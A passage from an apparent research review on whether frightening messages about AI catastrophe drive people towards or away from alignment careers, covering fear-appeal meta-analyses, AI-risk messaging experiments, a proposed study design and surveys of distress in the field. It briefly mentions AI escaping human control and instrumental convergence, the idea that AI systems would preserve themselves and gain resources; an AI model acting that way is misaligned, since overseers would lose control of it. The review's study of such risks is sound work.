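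### The 2018 dispute

Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) made the disagreement public in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, which *Health Psychology Review* published in 2018 with seven replies. They argued that confronting people with the consequences of their behaviour changes it only under "specific, rare circumstances", because people with low efficacy react defensively. Organisations in the US also disagree. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, but the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

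Much of the debate about fear appeals concerned cigarette packets. John Malouff's reply, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, traces the case against them to two claims: that no convincing experiment has shown fear appeals working without high self-efficacy, and that smokers have little confidence in their ability to quit. If both are true, frightening pictures on packets should not work.

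Brewer and colleagues answered with a trial of 2,149 adult smokers in two American cities. For four weeks, some carried packets with pictures of the harms of smoking, and the others carried packets with the warnings that the United States had used for 30 years. The pictures led more smokers to forgo cigarettes, try to quit and stay off cigarettes for a week or more. The pictures came without any message about smokers' ability to quit, but they slightly raised smokers' confidence that they could. They did not change smokers' estimates of their own risk. They prompted the extra attempts to quit by causing fear and other unpleasant feelings, such as disgust and sadness.

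This trial is good evidence against the strong hypothesis, because it concerns real behaviour in people who find the recommended action hard. It is weaker evidence about avoidance, because smokers could not easily escape the warning. Someone who smoked a packet a day saw it about 600 times during the trial, whereas a programmer who finds AI risk upsetting can close the article and never open another. Smokers also know exactly what they are supposed to do, which prospective alignment researchers may not.

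By the end of the exchange, both sides accepted that threats have at best small effects on people with low efficacy, unless something else raises their efficacy. Brewer and colleagues agreed that the packets would probably work better with a message about self-efficacy, and that warnings should include such messages whenever possible. The two sides still disagreed about whether a warning without such a message does harm or just has little effect.

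### Which information about the remedy helps

Tannenbaum and colleagues counted any assurance as an efficacy statement, whether it concerned the remedy or the reader's ability to use it. Bigsby and Albarracín separated the two, and also separated silence from discouragement. Their meta-analysis covers 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants and counts only intentions and behaviour. The table shows the average effect of a fear appeal, adjusted for topic, with the number of comparisons in brackets:

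| Type of information | Encouraging | Absent | Discouraging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whether the remedy works (response efficacy) | 0.35 (81) | 0.18 (60) | 0.23 (17) |
| Whether people can carry it out (self-efficacy) | 0.29 (44) | 0.31 (104) | 0.09 (10) |

Telling people that the remedy works roughly doubled the effect of the warning, but telling them that they were capable of using it made no detectable difference. Rogers and Witte both treat the two beliefs as necessary. Bigsby and Albarracín tested this with 19 within-experiment comparisons of participants who had all seen a frightening message but received different efficacy information. Encouraging information about the remedy had an effect of 0.73. Encouraging information about both the remedy and the participants' ability to use it had an effect of 0.81, and the difference between the two is well within chance. Both figures are close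 to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found for behaviour.

Self-efficacy may still matter. Only one experiment in this meta-analysis, Wurtele and Maddux's study of exercise, varied self-efficacy and response-efficacy information independently, so it provides little evidence about the effect of self-efficacy information alone. Such information may also fail to change beliefs, as when a leaflet says exercise is easy but leaves readers as doubtful as before. Bigsby and Albarracín cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues that looked at whether people's beliefs had actually changed. Interventions that raised only response efficacy had an effect of 0.38 on intentions and behaviour, and those that raised both beliefs had an effect of 0.98. Each figure rests on seven or eight studies, and some of the interventions were not fear appeals, but the difference suggests that self-efficacy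 matters when an intervention actually increases it.

Frightening messages still had a positive effect of 0.23 when readers also learned that the remedy was unreliable. This result is harder to explain, because under the strong hypothesis such messages should drive readers away. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that experimenters may have written their frightening messages more persuasively in other respects, or that any mention of efficacy, even a negative one, makes people think about what they could do. They also warn against drawing conclusions from so few comparisons, which included 1,311 people.

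Some of the discouraging messages were also mild. In one experiment, researchers told people that "even while using a condom, it is possible to become infected with HIV". Someone can believe that and still think a condom is much better than nothing. An engineer who reads that no current approach to alignment will work has much less reason to act. It would be unethical to test a message about HIV that left its readers equally hopeless.

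### Stronger fear

Witte predicts that beyond a certain point, more threat will make people with modest confidence in the remedy give up. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested whether very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones, using 21 samples from experiments with at least three levels of fear. The strongest messages did slightly worse on average, by 0.05, but the interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24. They interpret this to mean that extra fear stops helping after a certain level but does no harm.

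Effects varied widely between samples, from −2.58 to 1.06. An average over a whole audience could be near zero because more fear helps people with high efficacy and harms those with low efficacy. Only one experiment among the 21 samples, published by Chu in 1966, had separate results by efficacy, and it didn't show this pattern. Strong fear was more effective than moderate fear by 1.06 when efficacy was low and by 0.36 when it was high, and slightly less effective when efficacy was intermediate (−0.18). More than 200 people contributed to each figure, so small samples don't explain the contradiction with Witte's model. One experiment from the 1960s can't refute the model, but it is some evidence against the expectation that frightened people without a remedy will be the first to give up.

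Evidence on individuals is more favourable to Witte. Bigsby and Albarracín report that in recent studies that measured fear several times in the same person, instead of comparing groups, persuasion rises with fear and then falls. Comparing groups can miss this pattern if persuasion peaks at different levels of fear in different people. There are still too few of these studies for a meta-analysis, and it is unclear whether information about the remedy moves the peak.

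Two studies during the COVID-19 pandemic found that threat had little effect on people's intentions to follow health advice. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* tested about 370 people and found that intentions were about the same after a more threatening article (an average of 57.99) as after a milder one (58.12). But the more threatening article raised perceived threat by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the experiment hardly tested the effect of a strong warning. The article also didn't change people's belief in the remedy. In *No significant association of repeated messages with changes in health compliance*, people with greater perceived efficacy had stronger intentions to follow the advice, while perceived threat made no detectable difference. A pandemic may be an unusual test because most people had already heard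 many warnings, but people who read about AI risk every week may be in a similar position.

### Messages that mention death

Warnings about AI often mention extinction, so it matters whether talk of death changes how people respond. In 89 of the 248 samples, the messages included the word "death". According to terror management theory, people first try to push a reminder of death out of mind, for example by disputing the information, and only later try to bolster their self-esteem and pursue long-term goals such as a healthier life. Messages that mention death should therefore work better after a delay, and work badly if they ask people to give up something they are proud of.

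Tannenbaum and colleagues found neither prediction supported, but they treated two averages as different only if their confidence intervals did not overlap. That is stricter than the usual test of a difference. The averages themselves lean towards the theory:

| When the experimenters measured the response | Message mentions death | Message does not |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same day | 0.16 (70 samples) | 0.34 (124) |
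| 1 to 14 days later | 0.79 (5) | 0.02 (18) |
| More than 14 days later | 0.35 (14) | 0.46 (13) |

The same-day difference of 0.18 has a conventional confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.33, so mentioning death seems to weaken a message at first. The later figures come from few samples, and each row includes different people, so they can't show whether anyone was defensive at first and then accepted the message. If people do change in this way, a reader's first reaction to an article about extinction is a poor guide to what she will do a month later, and recruiters may be wrong to give up on people who react badly at first.

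The results on self-esteem also give some support to the theory. When messages asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, the average effect was −0.11 for messages that mentioned death and 0.48 for those that did not. The interval for the difference is about 0.03 to 1.15, and the 0.48 figure comes from only six samples. Two strongly negative results, −1.07 and −1.17, came from people committed to drink-driving in experiments that Shehryar and Hunt published in 2005. A machine-learning engineer who takes pride in building more capable systems might react in the same way to the claim that such systems could kill everyone, while someone with no stake in the technology would have less reason to.

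### Measures of avoidance

None of the averages so far measures avoidance. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so a woman who refuses to think about cancer after reading a leaflet looks the same in their data as one who found it dull. A meta-analysis can leave out avoidance even when an experiment was designed to study it. In 1987, Rippetoe and Rogers examined both helpful and unhelpful ways of coping with a health threat. The meta-analysis includes their experiment only as an effect of 0.69 on the intentions of 128 women, which shows that the warning persuaded them overall but omits their unhelpful coping.

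In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Allen found that strong fear appeals with low-efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses, and strong fear appeals with high-efficacy messages the most behaviour change. This is the most direct support for the central claim of Witte's model.

There are reasons to be cautious about the finding. Bigsby and Albarracín point out that Witte and Allen compared the combinations of threat and efficacy with an ordinary analysis of variance instead of the version designed for meta-analysis, which accounts for each study's precision. Witte and Allen also classed a message as high in efficacy if it gave either kind of assurance, so their result doesn't show which kind prevents defensiveness. As with Witte's questionnaire, some of the apparent defensiveness may be plain disagreement.

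Witte and Allen also found that strong fear appeals were more persuasive overall than weak ones. Defensiveness and persuasion can evidently rise together across an audience. This could be because some people become defensive while others are persuaded, as Witte's model implies, or because the same person does both, as Leventhal's allows. To find out which is right, researchers would have to report how many of the people who avoided a warning also acted on it, because group averages don't show this.

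These findings are consistent if low efficacy makes some people defensive but does not make the audience as a whole less willing to act than before. The prediction about prospective researchers would then be true of a minority. The size of that minority is unknown because no review has counted the people who disengaged.

### From health advice to careers

Of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, 145 consisted of students and 202 concerned health. The students were young and well educated, which makes them fairly similar to many prospective researchers. The average effect was 0.34 for students and 0.14 for the general population, though the difference could be due to chance. Samples with more women showed larger effects. The average sample was 66 per cent female, and if this trend holds for individuals, an all-male audience would show an effect of about 0.09. Engineering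 audiences are mostly male, so the overall average may overstate the effect on them.

Participants said whether they would use sunscreen, examine themselves for lumps or drive more slowly, all of which are much less demanding than a career. Few experiments varied how demanding the action was. One that did, published by Raleigh in 2002, found effects of −0.19 for men and −0.24 for women when the action was easy, and −0.25 for men and −0.78 for women when it was demanding. These estimates are very unreliable because each comparison included only 10 to 17 people. There is therefore little evidence on how responses to fear appeals depend on how demanding an action is, which is the main consideration in a decision to retrain.

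Warnings about dangers that people face together seem to work less well than warnings about personal ones. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.06 for environmental and social topics, compared with 0.55 for cancer. The 0.06 comes from 11 comparisons with 2,228 people in total, so its confidence interval should run from at least −0.02 to 0.14, which is wider than the published one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a higher average, 0.24, for similar topics, partly because they also counted attitudes. People who recycle get almost none of the benefit themselves, and the same is true of alignment researchers. The environmental studies are therefore a better guide to alignment than the cancer studies, and they suggest that a warning alone will recruit few people.

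Most participants also saw a single message. The experimenters measured the response on the same day in about 80 per cent of the samples and waited more than two weeks in only 27 samples. Someone considering alignment research may read about the danger for months, talk it over with friends and change her mind several times. Repetition might reduce her fear, or it might turn a passing reaction into a habit of avoidance, and we can't tell which from experiments that used a single message.

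Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals had a larger average effect when they recommended something people do once, such as getting a vaccination (0.43), than something they have to keep doing, such as exercising (0.21). The intervals, 0.30 to 0.56 and 0.14 to 0.29, do not overlap. A likely explanation is that doing something once takes less effort, although the two groups of studies also differed in topic.

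Entering alignment research involves both one-off and sustained actions. Registering for an introductory course is a one-off action, similar to signing up for stress management training in the collection, and a frightening article may well prompt it. Two years of evening study, followed by repeated applications and a job in which most experiments fail, is closer to taking up exercise. It is also harder, because people can exercise regularly without giving up their salary.

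## What experiments on messages about AI risk found

Researchers have tested warnings about AI, but mostly on the general public and without asking about careers. Their experiments are still useful for learning whether people deny a frightening message about AI and whether they want to hear more after reading one.

### Fearful and hopeful articles

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article, and a control group read none of them. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The fear article dealt only with these dangers, the hope article also described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

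In Witte's model, the fear article presented a threat without a remedy. It raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Among those who had read the fear article, 9 per cent chose 7, compared with 2 per cent of the control group, and the share who chose 1 was a third of the control group's. The effect would probably have been larger if readers had found the fear article as credible as the others.

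The fear article also raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. Readers were more likely to favour a pause if they felt more afraid and less likely if they felt more hopeful.

The results for regulation were different. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support, with no significant difference between them. The hope article produced the highest average, partly because its readers were more confident that regulation would work. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was about *d* = 0.23 or larger, so it can't establish whether hope persuades people better than fear.

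People who read the fear article had stronger intentions than the control group to look for information about the risks and to start a conversation about them within six months. The hope article had the same effect. Both effects were fairly small, and stronger emotions of either kind went with stronger intentions. These results are the most relevant to the prediction, and they count against the strong efficacy hypothesis, at least for actions as easy as reading and talking. A minority may still have wanted to avoid the subject.

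Roniger advises caution because it was her first study of this kind, she tested too many things without robust hypotheses, and she had trouble choosing the statistical analysis. A reader of her summary raised the more basic problem that she used only one article for each emotion, so some other property of the articles might explain the differences. Roniger replied that she had written all three herself to keep them comparable, but agreed that they certainly differed in other ways, which was why she had asked people what they felt while reading.

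Those ratings only partly solve the problem, because she could randomise which article people read but not how they felt about it. Someone already worried about AI might feel more fear while reading and also favour a pause, even if the article had not changed their opinion. Using several articles of each kind would have been a better safeguard.

### Whether people deny the danger

In most of these studies, people's estimates of the danger rose after they heard a frightening message. If they had defended themselves by denying the message, their estimates should have fallen or stayed the same.

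The largest study is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. A control group saw no headlines. The other participants each saw five headlines with short introductory texts, all about either catastrophic risks from AI, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

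Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the standard deviation was about one point, which is common on such scales, the effects were roughly *d* = 0.25 to 0.28. The increase on a ten-point scale in the third experiment was 0.31, but it was no longer significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

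Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They did not vary what people read about possible remedies, so their experiments can't test either efficacy hypothesis. They also invited some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development. This could have been a useful measure of action, but they do not report in their article whether the headlines affected signing.

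People in every group thought AI was less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than immediate harm. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says respondents worried much more about present risks than about future catastrophes. Many people who ignore warnings about extinction may therefore have no fear to control, like the householders who never tested for radon.

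Two smaller studies used much bleaker messages. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed real news items to seven groups of 50 Americans. One item was an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who argued that building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone. Its readers' average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose by 11 percentage points, the largest increase for any of the seven items. Their concern rose by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The other items raised concern by amounts ranging from 0.7 points for a Fox News video to 1.5 for items from CNN and *The Economist*.

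The other study took place at a public event at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report what the audience thought before and after a 13-minute talk by Soares, who co-wrote the book, and a longer discussion in which Kestin raised counterarguments. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate among the 89 people who completed both surveys rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range and six to a lower one. None of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject lowered their estimate.

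Neither study had a control group, and people who answer the same questions just before and just after a warning may guess what the researchers hope to see. *Effective AI Outreach* used an even weaker measure. Its pilot experiment gave people about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks, then asked whether they had become more concerned. Seventy-nine per cent said they had, but people are likely to say yes to a question like that.

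The Harvard survey's main analysis may also have missed the people most relevant to disengagement. Of the 129 people who answered the questions before the event, 40 did not answer them afterwards, and Kestin and Soares left them out of that analysis. Those 40 would include anyone who walked out because they found the talk unbearable, as well as people who left for unrelated reasons.

A higher estimate of the danger is evidence against denial, but not against avoidance. A person can leave a talk about AI risk convinced that AI will probably kill everyone and decide never to read about it again. Neither the Existential Risk Observatory nor Kestin and Soares followed people up to check whether this happened.

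### Machine-learning researchers

Most of these participants could not have become alignment researchers without years of study. The Harvard sample included four undergraduates and nine graduate students, professional students or postdocs, from all subjects. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed people who already had many of the skills alignment research needs. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and 9 per cent already worked on AI safety.

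Each expert read one of four texts, assigned at random. In one, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, summarised the case for worrying about alignment. In another, Bill Joy warned about dangerous technologies in general. In the third, Leopold Aschenbrenner described a vivid scenario set in the near future. The fourth, used for comparison, was a *WIRED* article that discussed preventing misuse of AI but didn't mention extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

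Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance, and even Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario had much the same effect as the *WIRED* article. Field suggests that the experts may have been defensive, but they may equally have had settled opinions that one short text was unlikely to change. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only very large differences between the texts. The other 24 might have stopped because the subject upset them, but people also drop out of online surveys for unrelated reasons.

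Some of the experts' comments look like ordinary disagreement. One complained of a text, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph. On Witte's questionnaire, both comments would count as rejecting the message.

Field's survey also points to a simpler explanation than fear for why experts stay out of alignment research. Many had apparently never encountered instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to preserve themselves and gain resources, which is central to the case for AI risk. Sixty-three per cent had either never heard of the term or knew only the name. Those who knew the idea were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated, although the correlation was weak (−0.23) and worried people may read more about safety. Few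 experts rejected the subject outright, since 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

None of the survey questions were about careers. An expert could finish the survey somewhat more worried but with no intention of changing jobs, or as sceptical as before but curious about a research problem.

### Whether people avoid thoughts of extinction

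Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction fail to mobilise the public for three psychological reasons. They draw on terror management theory to argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death by minimising or rejecting the message. They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid AI progress seem unrealistic, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs and children instead of extinction.

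Their main evidence is an October 2025 test of 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person was shown four randomly chosen messages 15 times, and each time picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

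This is good evidence about which themes Americans find most compelling, but it doesn't show that messages about extinction backfire, because the method measures only relative preference. Even if all 18 messages made people more willing to act, one theme would still come last. The test had no control group, so Trippenbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extinction messages made people more or less willing to act than seeing no message.

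Their explanation, that people avoided the extinction messages because they mentioned death, is weaker still. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concerned death, yet they did moderately well. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute some of the appeal of messages about children to the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots, which focus groups repeatedly brought up. Searches for "AI suicide" also rose sharply after news of these deaths, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed low. People evidently do engage with some stories about AI and death. A lack of personal connection to an AI takeover fits this pattern better than a general avoidance of death.

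Disbelief in the risk may explain even more than feelings about death do. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which both experts and the public consider catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. Someone who doesn't expect a catastrophe has little reason to sign a petition to prevent one.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they infer these mechanisms from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. Existing experiments give the death-avoidance argument little support. Roniger's fear article made people more willing to read and talk about the risk, and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe made them take it a little more seriously. In health experiments, messages that mentioned death seemed to persuade less at first, but they still had a positive average effect.

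The argument may also not apply to prospective researchers. In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues say that warnings of mortal danger moved members of the AI safety community to act, and suggest that these people are unusual in their ability to engage with such messages. If so, a message that fails with the public could still recruit researchers, since the field needs only a small number of such people. Age may also matter, since people aged 18 to 24, the age of many students, ranked existential risk fourth of the six themes, while most other groups ranked it last or second to last.

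### Gloomy messages and effortful action

Reading an article or supporting a pause is very easy, so these experiments can't show what happens when a frightened person has to make an effort. The closest large test concerns climate change, which resembles AI risk in that people face it together and no individual can prevent it. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 kinds of message or exercise in 63 countries. It randomly assigned 59,440 people to one of these or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*, with about 5,000 people in each group.

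One group read a "doom and gloom" text about the terrors climate change could bring within a young adult's lifetime. Everyone then reported their beliefs, the policies they supported and whether they would share a post on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task to have real trees planted. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to find those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. One tree was planted for each completed page, up to eight, and participants could stop at any time.

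The gloomy text increased willingness to share the post, which was easy, by 12.1 per cent compared with the control group (94 per cent credible interval 9.8 to 14.6), more than any other intervention did. But it reduced tree planting, which was laborious. It also reduced support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change.

At first sight, this is what a pessimist about recruiting would expect, that frightened people spread the word but leave the work to others. Vlasceanu and colleagues mention learned helplessness as one possible explanation, since a terrifying account of climate change may make planting a few trees seem pointless, though strictly speaking that would be low response efficacy.

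Other details of the experiment make this explanation doubtful. Three other interventions also reduced tree planting, and two of them were hardly bleak. One invited people to work together with others in their country, and another asked them to write a letter to a child about what they were doing to protect the planet. All four interventions took longer to complete than the rest, and people who have set aside 15 minutes for a survey may run out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time spent on each intervention, some of the negative effects remained, so impatience may not fully explain the drop in tree planting.

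Just before the task, participants also learned that planting trees is one of the best ways to combat climate change, so even those who read the gloomy text had been told of a remedy. Either they no longer believed that trees would help, or something other than low perceived efficacy made them stop. In every group, people who were willing to share the post planted more trees than those who weren't, which suggests that people did not use sharing as an excuse for doing less.

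A message designed to strengthen collective efficacy also failed to increase tree planting, the laborious task, even after the adjustment for time. It described how earlier generations had begun to repair the ozone layer and how local protests had changed energy policy in the American Midwest. It did increase support for climate policies among people who already had some belief in climate change. Stories of other people's success may raise people's hopes for the group without convincing them that their own effort matters.

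In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) report a later tournament, run partly in response to these results. They assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 interventions or a control group. Some participants imagined a future in which the world had failed to deal with climate change. Others learned how much various actions reduce emissions, which is information about response efficacy. They report finding interventions that motivated both sharing and action without the earlier backfire effects. However, they measured action by asking what people intended to do. Each person also completed only one exercise, so the experiment can't show whether information about effective actions would have helped people whom a gloomy message had just frightened.

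### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary both threat and efficacy in messages about AI, and none appears to measure whether such messages make students or machine-learning researchers more interested in an alignment career. Roniger's experiment comes closest to varying both, but its mixed article differed from its fear article in other ways besides including a remedy.

A suitable experiment would recruit computer scientists, mathematicians and engineers, including students, who don't yet work on alignment. A short survey some weeks earlier would identify those who think an AI catastrophe is at least plausible, since the prediction applies only to them. The experimenters would then randomly assign them to these groups:

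| Warning about AI | Information about alignment research | People needed |
|---|---|---:|
| None (an unrelated article) | None | 393 |
| Moderate | Reasons to think it helps | 785 |
| Moderate | Reasons to doubt that it helps | 785 |
| Strong | Reasons to think it helps | 785 |
| Strong | Reasons to doubt that it helps | 785 |
| Strong | None | 393 |
| **Total** | | **3,926** |

The numbers assume that the experimenters want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. To compare two groups, they need this many people in each:

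*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 393

This would be enough to test the strong efficacy hypothesis, by comparing people who read a strong warning that doesn't mention research with people who read the unrelated article.

Testing Witte's central claim requires more people. Suppose that the strong warning, compared with the moderate one, makes readers who have reasons for doubt more avoidant by 0.2 and has no effect on readers who have reasons for confidence. To detect this, experimenters have to estimate the difference between the warning's effects on the two kinds of reader. That estimate depends on four averages instead of two, each with its own error, so each group needs twice as many people, or 785.

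Each version should have several articles of the same length, to avoid both the problem of having one article per emotion and the differences in reading time that complicate the climate results. The information about research can be honest in every group because experts disagree about how much current work helps. Afterwards, every participant should receive both sides of the argument. The experimenters should also check that the articles changed what people believed about the danger and the remedy. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI? (2026)* included a comparable check. Its main experiment compared ways of describing AI, but one group read a packet of "doomsday" articles so the researchers could see whether a single reading session shifted opinions at all.

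Right after reading, participants would rate their fear, the severity of the danger, the value of alignment research and their own ability to contribute. To measure avoidance without relying on self-reports, the experimenters could let participants choose what to read next from a list that included news about AI risk. The experimenters could repeat the offer by email two weeks later, when anyone who was merely tired of the subject would have had a rest from it. Asking about policy work and donations would identify people who preferred another way of reducing the danger.

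It is easy to ask people whether a career interests them, but their behaviour would be more convincing evidence. The experimenters could offer places on an introductory course and record who enrolled. With 785 people in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference between 10 per cent enrolment in one group and about 15 per cent in another. Applications for fellowships or jobs would be much rarer. To detect an increase from 1 to 2 per cent over the following year, the experimenters would need about 2,300 people in each group.

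## What people in and near the field report

Until someone runs such an experiment, the most direct evidence comes from people who have already had to decide what to do about AI risk. Some have answered surveys or given interviews, and others have described their reactions in public. Most work in or near the field.

### Distress among people who keep working

Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people who work on large and neglected global problems. He described the results in 2026 on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Some respondents worked on AI and other threats to humanity's survival, and others on factory farming or on building effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

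Greenberg gave them a list of psychological difficulties and asked which they had experienced in their work:

| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
|---|---:|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (secretly fearing that one isn't good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
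| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

The median respondent chose six difficulties. Fifty-two per cent said these difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder.

People discussing the results online soon treated them as findings about AI safety workers, but Greenberg gave no separate figures for that group. Only about 60 to 110 people answered each question, and Rodriguez (2026), who hosted the episode, puts the total at about 80. Even if Greenberg had picked 80 respondents at random, the 29 per cent figure for hopelessness or depression would have a confidence interval of about 19 to 39 per cent.

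The most common complaint is being unable to stop thinking about work in the evening, which is the opposite of avoidance. Some people also check AI news compulsively. Greenberg compares them to a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly, after studying the weather reports and cancelling if the forecast is doubtful. The friend learns only that flying is safe after a lot of checking, and so stays afraid.

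Checking the news to calm oneself does nothing about the danger, so in Witte's terms it is closer to fear control than to danger control, although it isn't the usual avoidance or denial. Frightened people who react this way may be unhappy and unproductive without leaving the field.

Guilt about resting also makes most sense if people think another hour of work would do some good, though they can feel guilty out of habit. Greenberg remarked to Rodriguez that someone who felt unable to make any difference might feel "off the hook". One respondent wrote that no amount of work ever seemed enough, because the need was effectively unlimited.

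The survey's best support for the prediction is the 45 per cent who had considered cutting back or leaving because of psychological strain. But hopelessness can't account for all of them. Even if the 29 per cent who reported hopelessness or depression were all in this group, they would make up less than two-thirds of it. Greenberg also combined hopelessness and depression in one answer because they so often occur together, so some of the 29 per cent may have been depressed without doubting that their work could help.

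Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. According to them, people often feel elated when they first take the ideas seriously, and then slip into a constant low-level state of emergency. Over the years this can turn into burnout, with bouts of frantic work followed by collapse. Some clients grow hopeless as they discover the problem is harder than they thought. Because their hopelessness follows long effort, it resembles learned helplessness more than a reaction to a frightening article.

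Some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they began doing something about the problem, even something small. A couple complained that a question about how hard the work had been on their mental health didn't let them answer that it had helped.

Greenberg links this to behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which people schedule activities they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy them, and then compare the prediction with the experience, which is usually better. Seligman and colleagues cured their helpless dogs in a somewhat similar way, by making them move instead of waiting for them to want to. If the treatment works for dread about AI, then some of the hopelessness that seems to cause inaction is partly a result of that inaction. But anyone whose anxiety rose after starting may have left before Greenberg ran the survey.

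### Catastrophic risk or insecure work

People who discussed the survey online disagreed about what causes the distress. One commenter argued that AI safety has simply reproduced a familiar kind of high-pressure office, with long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers. The commenter also warned against attributing the distress to concern for humanity's future, because that explanation is flattering and people would rather believe it than blame a badly run workplace.

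The commenter wanted to show that early-career academics have similar complaints, so they had a language model collect figures from published studies. The studies used different questions and different groups, so the figures can't show which profession is worse off. For instance, wanting a better work-life balance isn't the same as being unable to switch off from work.

Someone else replied that young academics are distressed because they are badly paid and there are too many of them for the available jobs, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. If people in AI safety are just as unhappy without those pressures, the subject itself may be the cause. But a field can have plenty of money and still offer insecure work, and many people in AI safety live on fellowships and grants that last a few months.

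A third commenter thought that the high stakes both attract people and wear them down. If so, the people most convinced of the danger would be both the most anxious and the most committed. A survey could then find that anxious people are no more likely to leave than calm ones, even if anxiety itself makes people more likely to leave, because the anxious people are also more committed.

Greenberg's figures give some support to the ordinary explanation. Fear of death, the difficulty most closely tied to extinction, was the least common of those he reported, while the most common ones occur in many demanding jobs. But someone who lies awake because of AI might well tick "anxiety" or "switching off" instead. It would help to compare respondents by the cause they work on. People who work on factory farming have similar careers and deal with a distressing subject, but one that does not threaten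 their own lives. If they were as anxious as the people working on AI, personal danger would be an unlikely explanation.

If people leave the field because their work is insecure, a permanent post should keep them in it even when they are pessimistic about AI, but a better contract won't help much if they leave out of dread.

### Working without expecting success

In early 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that respondents generally did not believe current research was on track to solve alignment. The most common answer was "somewhat disagree". Respondents also thought existing projects left many plausible approaches unexplored.

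All of them were nonetheless working on the problem. Eighteen per cent led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, and roughly 40 per cent had been involved for at least two years. People can evidently work in the field while having little confidence in its progress.

This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it might seem, because someone who says research is not on track may still think success is possible. A researcher who thinks the field is taking the wrong approach may consider her own approach more valuable for that reason, and AE Studio, which favours neglected approaches, drew much the same conclusion. About two-thirds of respondents also supported pausing or slowing AI development, and someone who is pessimistic about research can still believe that a slowdown would give it time to succeed.

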